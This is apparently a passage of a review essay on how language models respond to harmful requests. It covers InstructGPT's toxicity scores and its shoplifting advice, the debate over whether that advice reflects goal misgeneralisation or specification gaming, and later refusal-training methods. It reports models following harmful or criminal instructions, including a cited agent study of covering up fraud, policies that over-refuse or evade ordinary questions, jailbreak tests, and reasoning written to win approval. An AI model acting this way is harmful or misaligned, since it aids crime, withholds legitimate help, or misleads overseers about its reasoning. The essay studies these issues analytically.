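The scarcity of such requests also limits what the preference results can show. The researchers had put helpfulness first in the training data, but for the final evaluations they told labellers that a truthful and harmless answer should usually beat a more helpful one. They listed the promotion of illegal activity among the harms. InstructGPT still won easily, but the two sets of priorities usually favour the same answer to a request for career advice or a short story. A model could therefore do very well in this evaluation while complying with every harmful request it received.

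### The toxicity test

One evaluation did include a harmful instruction. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of almost 100,000 sentence openings, some innocuous and some offensive. The researchers had the models complete 5,000 of these openings, spread roughly evenly from least to most toxic. The Perspective API, an automatic service, then scored each completion from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Because the sample contained unusually many toxic openings, the scores are higher than they would be under the standard procedure.

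The models completed the sentences under three conditions. In one, the prompt began with an instruction to finish the sentence "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". In another it had no instruction, and in the last it asked for "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the average scores of the 175B models:

| Model | Respectful instruction | No instruction | Biased and offensive instruction |
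|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| Supervised model | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| PPO without pretraining text | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's average score was 16% lower than GPT-3's. The researchers also report that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs in this condition, which presumably compares counts of outputs, not averages. Without an instruction, the two models scored practically the same. With the offensive instruction, InstructGPT's score was 40% higher.

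The training made the model more responsive to the instruction, whether it asked for respectful or offensive output. Switching from the respectful instruction to the offensive one raised GPT-3's score by 0.052 and InstructGPT's by 0.204, about four times as much. If the training had taught a general aversion to offensive language, InstructGPT should have scored lower than GPT-3 in all three conditions.

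The increase under the offensive instruction appears only in the models trained with PPO. The supervised model scored lower than GPT-3 in every condition. This difference does not establish that reinforcement learning made the models follow harmful instructions, because the supervised model had also trained for longer than the PPO models on the labellers' written answers. In the other two conditions, labellers rated the supervised model's completions as the least natural continuations, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or degenerate. Such text can get a low toxicity score even if the model has not learned to avoid toxic content. The pretraining text mixed into PPO probably did not cause the increase, since the score was just as high without it.

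Model size also mattered, though not consistently. Under the offensive instruction, the 1.3B InstructGPT model's toxicity score was only 5% higher than that of GPT-3 at the same size, while the 6B model's was nearly twice as high as its counterpart's. The larger models trained with PPO produced very toxic text even when the sentence opening was mild, so they were not just matching its tone.

Human ratings support part of this result. Labellers judged completions that the 175B GPT-3, supervised and InstructGPT models wrote for 1,729 openings. Like the automatic scores, their ratings showed InstructGPT to be less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic without one. Labellers did not rate completions written with the offensive instruction, so the finding most relevant to harmful requests depends on automatic scores alone. That gap is probably too large to be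 explained entirely by scoring errors, but its exact size is uncertain.

The respectful instruction did not reduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in a detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how strongly each model favoured one version. InstructGPT was about as one-sided as GPT-3 without an instruction, and became more one-sided when told to be respectful and unbiased. The researchers saw no clear pattern in its preferences and think that instructions may simply make the model more certain of its choices.

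In the toxicity test, InstructGPT complied with a harmful instruction more fully than GPT-3 did. The labellers' priorities may have rewarded this directly during training, or InstructGPT may have generalised from following harmless instructions, and the scores don't show which. The test also used only one wording of one kind of harmful request. Offensive language is easy for a program to score, but producing it has little in common with giving practical help in committing a crime. The paper includes only one answer to a request for that kind of help, a question about shoplifting.

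## A single sample: the answer to a question about shoplifting

In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues show what the 175B versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT wrote when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced four more questions, one about getting out of paying for a car, one about getting away with murder and two about relationships. InstructGPT wrote a long paragraph of advice. It began by saying that no method is guaranteed, went through several approaches and ended with a general recommendation. It did not decline, warn the user or mention that shoplifting is a crime.

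### How much one answer can show

The researchers hand-picked the prompt to show InstructGPT following a potentially harmful instruction, but they did not hand-pick the answer. They sampled InstructGPT at a temperature of 1, which draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. They used 0.7 for GPT-3 because it writes poorly at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely.

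The sample therefore shows that InstructGPT could give this kind of answer to a plain request, with no trick in the wording. It is weak evidence of how often the model did so, because by the usual 95% standard a single compliant answer rules out only compliance rates below 5%. Ten random answers, all compliant, would have ruled out rates below 74%, but only for this prompt, which the researchers had chosen because it illustrated the behaviour.

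Ouyang and colleagues also claim more broadly that their models follow the user's instruction "in most cases", even if that could lead to harm, and they call this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They had probably seen many more outputs than they published, but the evidence they give alongside the claim is the toxicity test, which did not involve practical help with a crime.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) also began with a single striking output, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was covering up fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. The researchers then ran the scenario repeatedly on 16 models. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, nine of them in at least 80%, and the other four resisted. The models were acting as agents for a fictional company, so these rates are weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question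 about shoplifting. But they show how much models can differ, which a single sample from each would have largely hidden.

The comparison with GPT-3 is also limited because GPT-3 did not refuse the request. It continued the text as usual and might have given advice in response to a few-shot prompt. An evaluation that counted every unhelpful output as a refusal would wrongly make GPT-3 look cautious. The appendix also has no answer from the supervised model, so the comparison cannot show whether imitating labellers' answers was enough to produce the behaviour or whether PPO was needed.

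Ouyang and colleagues do not report checking whether the advice would work. The advice is fluent and on topic, but a shop detective might find it useless. InstructGPT could write confident answers that were wrong, as its answer about eating socks shows.

The three published answers about shoplifting, socks and the pumpkin are very similar in form. Each begins with "There is no" and then lists several possibilities. InstructGPT seems to have handled the request for help with theft like any other question. Three hand-picked prompts are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that training had taught the model a general way of answering, which it then applied to a harmful question.

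### What OpenAI told its labellers

The labellers' instructions partly determined whether the training rewarded such an answer. For the training data, OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluations because, the researchers explain, they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness.

The detailed instructions printed in the paper, including the rule against promoting illegal activity, are for the final evaluations. They define a harmless answer as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Labellers could still prefer an answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

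Under these rules, labellers should usually prefer a polite refusal to advice on shoplifting, though the rules leave some room for disagreement. In borderline cases, labellers had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task, and someone who wanted to steal would rather receive the advice. The rule on sexual and violent content also applies only when the user has not asked for it, so the instructions sometimes made harmlessness depend on the request.

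A labeller who put helpfulness first could easily have preferred the answer that gave advice. A conscientious labeller might therefore have ranked the same two answers one way for the training data and the opposite way for the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the shoplifting answer to their prioritising helpfulness in the training data. They say they allowed the model to produce harmful or dishonest answers if a user requested them. Their explanation is plausible, and they knew the instructions better than anyone else, but they did not test it by training a second model under different priorities.

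### Why OpenAI postponed refusals

The researchers had considered teaching the model to refuse and gave several reasons for leaving it until later. One was that harm depends on where and how a customer uses an answer. Another was that risks differ between applications, so customers would probably need to adjust what the model refuses when they use it. For instance, a children's homework helper and a tool for crime novelists should not have the same limits.

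They also worried about over-refusal. A model that learns to refuse help with shoplifting should also refuse help with burglary, but it should still answer a shopkeeper who asks how to prevent theft.

These are good reasons to add refusals carefully, but weaker reasons to put helpfulness first across the whole data set, since some requests are dangerous in almost any setting. The researchers expected their method to work for refusals too and planned to try it. They also suggested asking labellers to search for the model's worst behaviour and adding the results to the training data, which would have supplied the harmful requests that customers seldom sent.

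### How many training prompts were sensitive

Labellers marked some prompts as having sensitive content, and the share differed between the data sets:

| Data set | Training prompts marked sensitive | Validation prompts marked sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Reward model | 6.9% | 5.3% |

If these rates held throughout the training data, about 115 of the 12,725 prompts used for SFT and about 2,300 of the 33,207 used for the reward model were sensitive. These figures are rough because the annotation form changed during the project and labellers did not fill in every field for every prompt. The researchers give no share for the PPO prompts.

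Requests for help with crime were probably a small part of the total. If labellers used "sensitive" as broadly here as in their screening test, they would have applied it to a heated question about an election but might not have applied it to a calmly worded one about tax fraud.

The difference between the data sets also affects where the model could have learned caution. With so few sensitive prompts, the model had little chance to learn refusals by imitation during SFT, even if labellers had written them. The reward model had more to learn from, since 2,300 prompts with four to nine answers each would yield between about 14,000 and 83,000 pairs, before removing ties. The pairs that matter most for the shoplifting answer are those that compare a refusal with real help with something harmful, but how many there were is unknown.

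### An unintended goal that fitted the training data

Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They study systems that competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations even though the feedback in training was correct.

Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated world. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each incorrect one. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot just as skilfully and kept losing reward, although it received its past rewards as input and could in principle have used them to correct its behaviour.

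In training, following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order had led to the same behaviour. The rewards were correct but were consistent with both goals. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues exclude such failures because the agent no longer does anything competently.

Their definition has two parts. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data, is enough to make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting,

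- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. The definition does not require the model to want anything or to have an internal representation of what it is aiming for.

Shah and colleagues present the shoplifting answer as a "possible example". The intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the unintended one was to be informative, even when this does harm. They speculate that InstructGPT's fine-tuning contained few harmful questions. The two goals lead to the same answer when somebody asks a question like who built the Statue of Liberty, and differ only when the information itself is harmful.

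There is some evidence that InstructGPT could decline a question. In one version of the TruthfulQA test, Ouyang and colleagues instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The models trained with PPO then tended to give uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and did this better than GPT-3. This suggests that a suitable prompt could have produced a refusal, although declining out of uncertainty is different from declining to prevent harm.

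The evidence that InstructGPT consistently pursued the other goal is weaker. Showing that the model was reliably informative would require many answers to harmful questions, checked for quality. Shah and colleagues had much better evidence for another language-model example. They gave DeepMind's model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities whose values had to be requested. When they then gave it a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before answering. They had written the worked examples themselves, so they knew these were correct, and they tested 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. For InstructGPT, they had one published answer and had to ask one of the model's creators what the feedback had been like.

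### Did the feedback favour the answer?

Shah and colleagues raise the main objection to their own reading. Labellers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer during training. If they did, this is specification gaming, which means unwanted behaviour that the feedback itself rewards. The word "gaming" is a little misleading here because it suggests that the model exploited an oversight, when OpenAI had knowingly chosen the priorities.

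The two explanations differ on whether labellers would have preferred a polite refusal to the advice, had the model given one during training. If so, the feedback was right and the model generalised badly from it; if not, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, because some labellers preferred such answers and others did not. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the shoplifting answer was an example of goal misgeneralisation.

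They do state that the answer violates the requirement to be harmless, which forbids promoting illegal behaviour. However, that prohibition appears in the instructions for the final evaluation. The violation shows that the answer was not what OpenAI ultimately wanted, but not that the training feedback had discouraged it.

Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they use in training, and the one that best describes the resulting behaviour. For InstructGPT, OpenAI deliberately let the first two differ, since it wanted harmless answers but told labellers to rank helpful ones first. The written instructions therefore misspecified the intended objective. The labellers' choices could still have matched that objective better than their instructions did, because people who had passed a test for noticing harm may have been reluctant to reward advice on theft.

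RLHF adds a complication because the policy learns from the reward model's scores, not directly from the labellers. Suppose labellers preferred the refusal every time they compared one with a harmful answer, but made too few of these comparisons for the reward model to learn the preference. The reward model might then have scored the shoplifting advice higher because it resembled other detailed, well-organised answers, and PPO would have rewarded the advice even though every human judgement was correct. In that case, the failure to generalise would have been in the reward model. Finding the cause would require knowing both what the labellers preferred and how the reward model scored the two answers, and Ouyang and colleagues report neither for this prompt.

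*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a comment expressing a similar doubt, that some of the language-model examples might be specification gaming or a failure of capability. A model that could not tell harmful questions from harmless ones would be an example of a capability failure. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes the sphere and arithmetic examples but does not discuss InstructGPT.

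### An illustration with invented numbers

The reward loss and the formula for the ideal policy show how much could depend on the labellers' preferences. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers the shoplifting advice to a polite refusal. If the reward model learns this share exactly, the advice will score ln(p / (1 − p)) more than the refusal, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column shows how the ideal policy, with β = 0.02 as before, changes the supervised model's odds:

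| Labellers who prefer the advice | Score gap, advice minus refusal | Effect on the odds of advice against refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | multiplied by about 640 million |
| 50% | 0 | unchanged |
| 49% | −0.04 | divided by about 7.4 |
| 40% | −0.41 | divided by about 640 million |

Suppose also that the supervised model gives the advice 999 times in 1,000 and refuses once. If 60% of labellers prefer the advice, the ideal policy almost always gives it, and specification gaming is the right description. If only 40% prefer it, the ideal policy gives the advice about once in 640,000 answers.

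An even split is closest to the noisy feedback that InstructGPT's author described. The learned gap is then 0, and the ideal policy still gives the advice 999 times in 1,000. Noisy feedback leaves the model with the habit it had before reinforcement learning, rather than making it neutral between helping and refusing. Labellers who put helpfulness first had written the answers that formed this habit.

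Even a clear preference for refusals might not have changed the model's behaviour. If 40% of labellers prefer the advice, the formula strongly favours refusing, but if the model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, PPO would probably never sample a refusal to reinforce. The trained model may then continue to give the advice, even though most labellers preferred refusals and the reward model scored them higher. This would not be specification gaming. It would not fit the usual picture of goal misgeneralisation either, because the model would already have been getting less reward than it could on a training prompt.

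The reward model might also have learned the wrong preference by chance, since only one person judged most comparisons. If 40% of labellers prefer the advice and ten different labellers each judge one such comparison, there is about a one in six chance that most of them will prefer the advice. With 100 comparisons, that chance falls to about 2%. Having few harmful prompts therefore makes the feedback on them less reliable and also gives the policy less training on them.

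### How the example has been used, and why the cause matters

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite the example in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where they argue that future AI systems may learn goals that conflict with human interests. They call the example "speculative" and attribute to Shah and colleagues the conjecture that InstructGPT competently answers questions about committing crimes because of goal misgeneralisation rather than a faulty reward.

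Their summary makes the case look stronger than it is. They say the developers "didn't intend it to answer" these questions, but Ouyang and colleagues say they allowed such answers. They also leave out the rival explanation that Shah and colleagues raised. Their larger argument does not depend on this example, because they also cite an experiment in which an agent trained to collect keys for opening boxes kept collecting keys it no longer needed.

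The cause matters to a developer who wants to prevent such answers, because the remedies differ. If labellers preferred the advice, the developer has to change the labellers' instructions, and ranking answers to more harmful prompts under the old instructions would make the problem worse. If PPO never sampled a refusal, labellers can write refusals for the supervised stage.

If the feedback was correct but covered too few situations, the natural remedy is more varied training data. Shah and colleagues tried this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far right of the level, the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. After they retrained it with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, it collected coins anywhere. Such a broad improvement from modest variety is encouraging for refusal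 training.

But the researchers knew in advance that they had to vary the coin's position. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that developers must anticipate the relevant kinds of variety before they deploy a system. Harmful requests vary in topic, wording, language and apparent purpose, and a developer may not know which of these the model has learned to rely on.

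## Training comparisons: preferences, written rules and reasoning about rules

OpenAI's labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing InstructGPT's training data, so developers who wanted refusals had to add them in other ways. Between 2022 and 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of harm, on a model's judgements under written principles, on reasoning about a written policy, and on a score that combines safety with helpfulness. They compared each new method with an older one. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the training method only if both models start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same prompts, but most of these comparisons change more than the training method.

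The methods differ most on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose a shopkeeper who wants to train staff asks a chatbot which tricks shoplifters use most often. A refusal would be useless to the shopkeeper, but a very detailed answer could also help a thief.

### Separate comparisons for help and harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers collected two sets of comparisons. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. They chose the more harmful reply, and the researchers counted the other as better. The main data set had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for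 harmlessness.

Under this scheme, the same two replies to the shopkeeper could receive opposite labels. A worker looking for help would choose a list of common tricks over "I can't answer that", while a worker on the red team would mark the list as more harmful, so the refusal would count as the better reply.

To measure this conflict, the researchers trained preference models (their name for reward models) on different mixtures of the two kinds of comparison. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of helpfulness data ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance (50%) on the other kind, which means they systematically scored the worse reply higher. For any given model size, only the mixture changed, so this is good evidence that the two data sets conflict. Some of the conflict may come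 from how the tasks were set up, since red-team workers never had to look for a reply that was both harmless and useful.

Preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and the larger models depended less on the proportions. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that a preference model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard.

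If so, a refusal depends on that first classification, and a detailed answer to a harmful request that reads like an ordinary one would score highly. The two data sets were also easy to tell apart. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to measure how far each prompt was from typical helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, this measure identified the red-team prompt about 85% of the time without using any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples it reached 94%, and even the 13-million-parameter model reached 86%. A network that small can't represent much about harm, so it probably relied on surface features such as vocabulary.

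More encouragingly, the preference models gave significantly lower scores to replies that another group had marked as harmful in conversations it had collected, even though these conversations probably differed a good deal from the training data. This test measured how the models score replies, but did not test whether they recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar words.

The researchers then used the preference models as the reward for reinforcement learning. Policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness remained very helpful and were far harder to red-team than policies trained only for helpfulness. Earlier in the project, many policies had given the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.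 "I can't answer that" scores well on almost every red-team prompt and is easy to learn. The KL penalty probably did little to limit how far training changed the policies, since its weight was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's.

The data also contained little guidance on what a good refusal looks like. Workers had picked the worse reply at each turn, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful and the comparisons mostly showed what to avoid. The researchers wanted a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan, which they compared to a hostage negotiator. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The shopkeeper could still get a bare refusal if the word "shoplifters" was enough to make the model treat the question like a red-team prompt.

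### A model's judgements under written principles

Anthropic's next method kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but did without human labels for harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them. The training went as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
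2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and instructs the model to criticise its own answer accordingly. The model points out that the answer invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content. It goes through four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers.
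5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another language model chooses between them under a principle picked at random from a second set of 16.
6. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on the human comparisons for helpfulness, then use it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

A policy can't learn from refusals it never produces, so steps 1 to 4 make harmless answers common before reinforcement learning begins. Bai and colleagues give this as the main purpose of the supervised stage.

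The labels in step 5 are probabilities. If the labelling model puts 70% on the first answer, the preference model is trained towards a 70% preference, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The researchers also tried having the labelling model reason step by step before choosing. It then put nearly all the probability on one answer, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. This limits the target score gap for any comparison to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

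One of the principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Such a person would probably tell the shopkeeper about common tricks in general terms. A principle based only on harmlessness might favour saying almost nothing, while the human comparisons for helpfulness would favour more detail. The likely result is a friendly answer with few specifics.

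#### The comparison with human harm labels

Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose between their replies, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with Constitutional AI less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The Constitutional AI models almost never gave evasive answers.

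All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, but they differed in other ways. The Constitutional AI models started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the RLHF models started from a pretrained one. Workers had produced the human harm labels under older instructions, which tended to reward evasion, but Bai and colleagues told the raters who evaluated the models to prefer an explanation to an evasive answer if both were equally harmless. The RLHF models were therefore evaluated under a different standard from the one used to train them. The result shows that a model's labels can replace human harm labels, but people working under the new instructions might have produced equally good ones.

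Explanations did not improve a model's score on a second measure. The researchers trained a model to predict how a red-team worker would rate the success of an attempt to provoke harm, and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, both the RLHF models trained on human harm labels and the Constitutional AI models became less harmful during training.

The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful. It was trained on the same red-team prompts as the others, but its preference model had learned only from comparisons about helpfulness. The preference model apparently favoured helpful answers to harmful requests too, and training on its scores led the policy to produce them. This result is evidence on whether learning to follow ordinary instructions makes a model follow harmful ones, which InstructGPT's published results could not settle.

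Some of the smaller experiments raise doubts about how much the principles contributed. Using more of them made the rewritten answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. For large models, skipping the criticism step made no noticeable difference. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. Policies trained for too long began adding stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

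Constitutional AI still depended on people to think of harmful requests. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 after seeing examples. If both sources missed a kind of request, the principles could not be used to label responses to it.

### Reasoning over the text of a policy

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, people or an AI model apply the rules to produce labels, and the policy trains only on those labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a way to train a model on the rules themselves. Melody Guan and colleagues developed the method for OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. They argue that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rules from them, and that this leads to poor decisions in unfamiliar cases.

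The researchers began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, they placed the relevant part of OpenAI's policy before the conversation and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the remaining prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples. Because the recorded reasoning refers to the policy, the model learned to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge model that could consult the policy. The process did not require people to write or label answers.

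OpenAI illustrates the result with a hand-picked example in which a user wants to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user disguises the request by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it and goes through the policy, and it then refuses.

A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog post about the method, describes a history teacher who graded pupils on their accounts of how they had done their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. A model could similarly learn to write reasoning that earns approval. The post notes that OpenAI reduces this risk by judging the reasoning only when it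 selects examples for fine-tuning, and not when it assigns rewards in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI compared o1 with its earlier model GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test used harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks intended to get past a refusal. Another, XSTest, used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The o1 model was better at refusing the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. According to the *o1 system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, o1 and GPT-4o were both close to perfect on its standard refusal test. OpenAI therefore needed harder tests to measure further progress.

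We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because GPT-4o differs from o1 in its general abilities and answers without a long chain of thought, and the other companies' models differ in almost everything. OpenAI's researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed, and those experiments are better evidence that the method matters. According to the paper's introduction, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, fine-tuning on the reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined it.

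In the shopkeeper's case, the response the judge would reward depends on the policy. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing at the time required a model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. The judge would reward a full answer if it classified the question as being about preventing theft, but a refusal if it classified the question as too close to a request for shoplifting advice.

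### Rewarding safe help instead of a yes-or-no refusal

OpenAI's next method removed most of this yes-or-no choice. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse or comply according to the user's apparent intent. They asked it twice for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance. It answered fully when they presented the question as an engineering problem, but refused when they asked how to light the material.

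Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. It builds on deliberative alignment, but the fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In one published training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and leave the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. InstructGPT had answered a very similar question about shoplifting with a paragraph of advice.

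In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

An answer that seriously violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, a dangerous but perfectly helpful answer would get the same reward as a safe but useless one. Indirect help, such as suggesting safer alternatives, also raises the helpfulness score, so a thoughtful refusal can get a higher reward than a bare one.

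With invented scores, a bare refusal to the shopkeeper might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A detailed guide to defeating security tags might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.18. An overview of common tricks and warning signs might have h = 0.8 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.8. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing supports this ranking. It allows general information, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work, but rules out answers that would make a crime materially easier. If the user had announced a plan to steal, the policy would require the model to refuse even the overview of tricks and warning signs.

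#### How the controlled comparison came out

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they trained with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One version learned to refuse or comply, and the other had safe-completion training. Their second comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

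Three to five people then rated each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Measure | Controlled model, refusal training | Controlled model, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its counterpart | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

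In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the model much more helpful and slightly safer. It also reduced the share of answers in the lowest safety category by a third. The larger safety gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking may be partly due to other differences between those models.

Yuan and colleagues also had a reasoning model grade four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The grader sorted the prompts by intent. On prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, the controlled safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers than its counterpart. On openly malicious prompts, the two models were similarly safe overall, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on prompts about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

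On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer containing safety advice scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point on every bare refusal by adding safety advice, without giving users anything they asked for. The human ratings don't have this problem because the reviewers decided for themselves what was helpful.

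On another 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the controlled models were equally safe and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high for 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled pair provides the clearest evidence that changing only the safety training can make a model more helpful without making it less safe. It is unclear which part of the change was responsible, because safe-completion training uses both different written examples and a different reward. Judging the answer instead of the request should also make wording matter less, but testing that requires the same request in several wordings, and these prompts were simply those that users had sent.

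Yuan and colleagues mention that Anthropic similarly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within its policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues the same aim without further training, by adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes. The method is meant only to make the response more constructive, not to change whether the model refuses.

### Comparisons on open models

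Outside researchers can't retrain o1 or GPT-5, but they can apply the same ideas to models whose parameters are public. Several have concluded that plain refusal training teaches something superficial. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that models trained directly to refuse relied on shortcuts that failed on unfamiliar attacks. Training them to reason about each request under written guidelines made them considerably more resistant. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model and found that SFT, RLHF and DPO often produce refusals without much reasoning behind them, which leaves models open to indirect or deceptive wording.

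But detailed rules do not always help. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tested deliberative alignment on open models, which usually reason less well than OpenAI's. Training that referred to long, explicit safety codes consistently made the models less helpful and only sometimes made them more harmless. Simple rules combined with example cases worked better. Weaker models may struggle to apply a long policy, in which case o1's success would depend on its reasoning ability as well as the training method.

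*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and a form of preference optimisation similar to DPO. It applied all three to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. This design separates the effect of the method from that of the base model much better than a comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. Training on reasoning changed how all three models computed a refusal. But no single method achieved all three of the properties tested, which were spreading refusals across many components of the network, preserving general ability and allowing refusals to be corrected with small edits.

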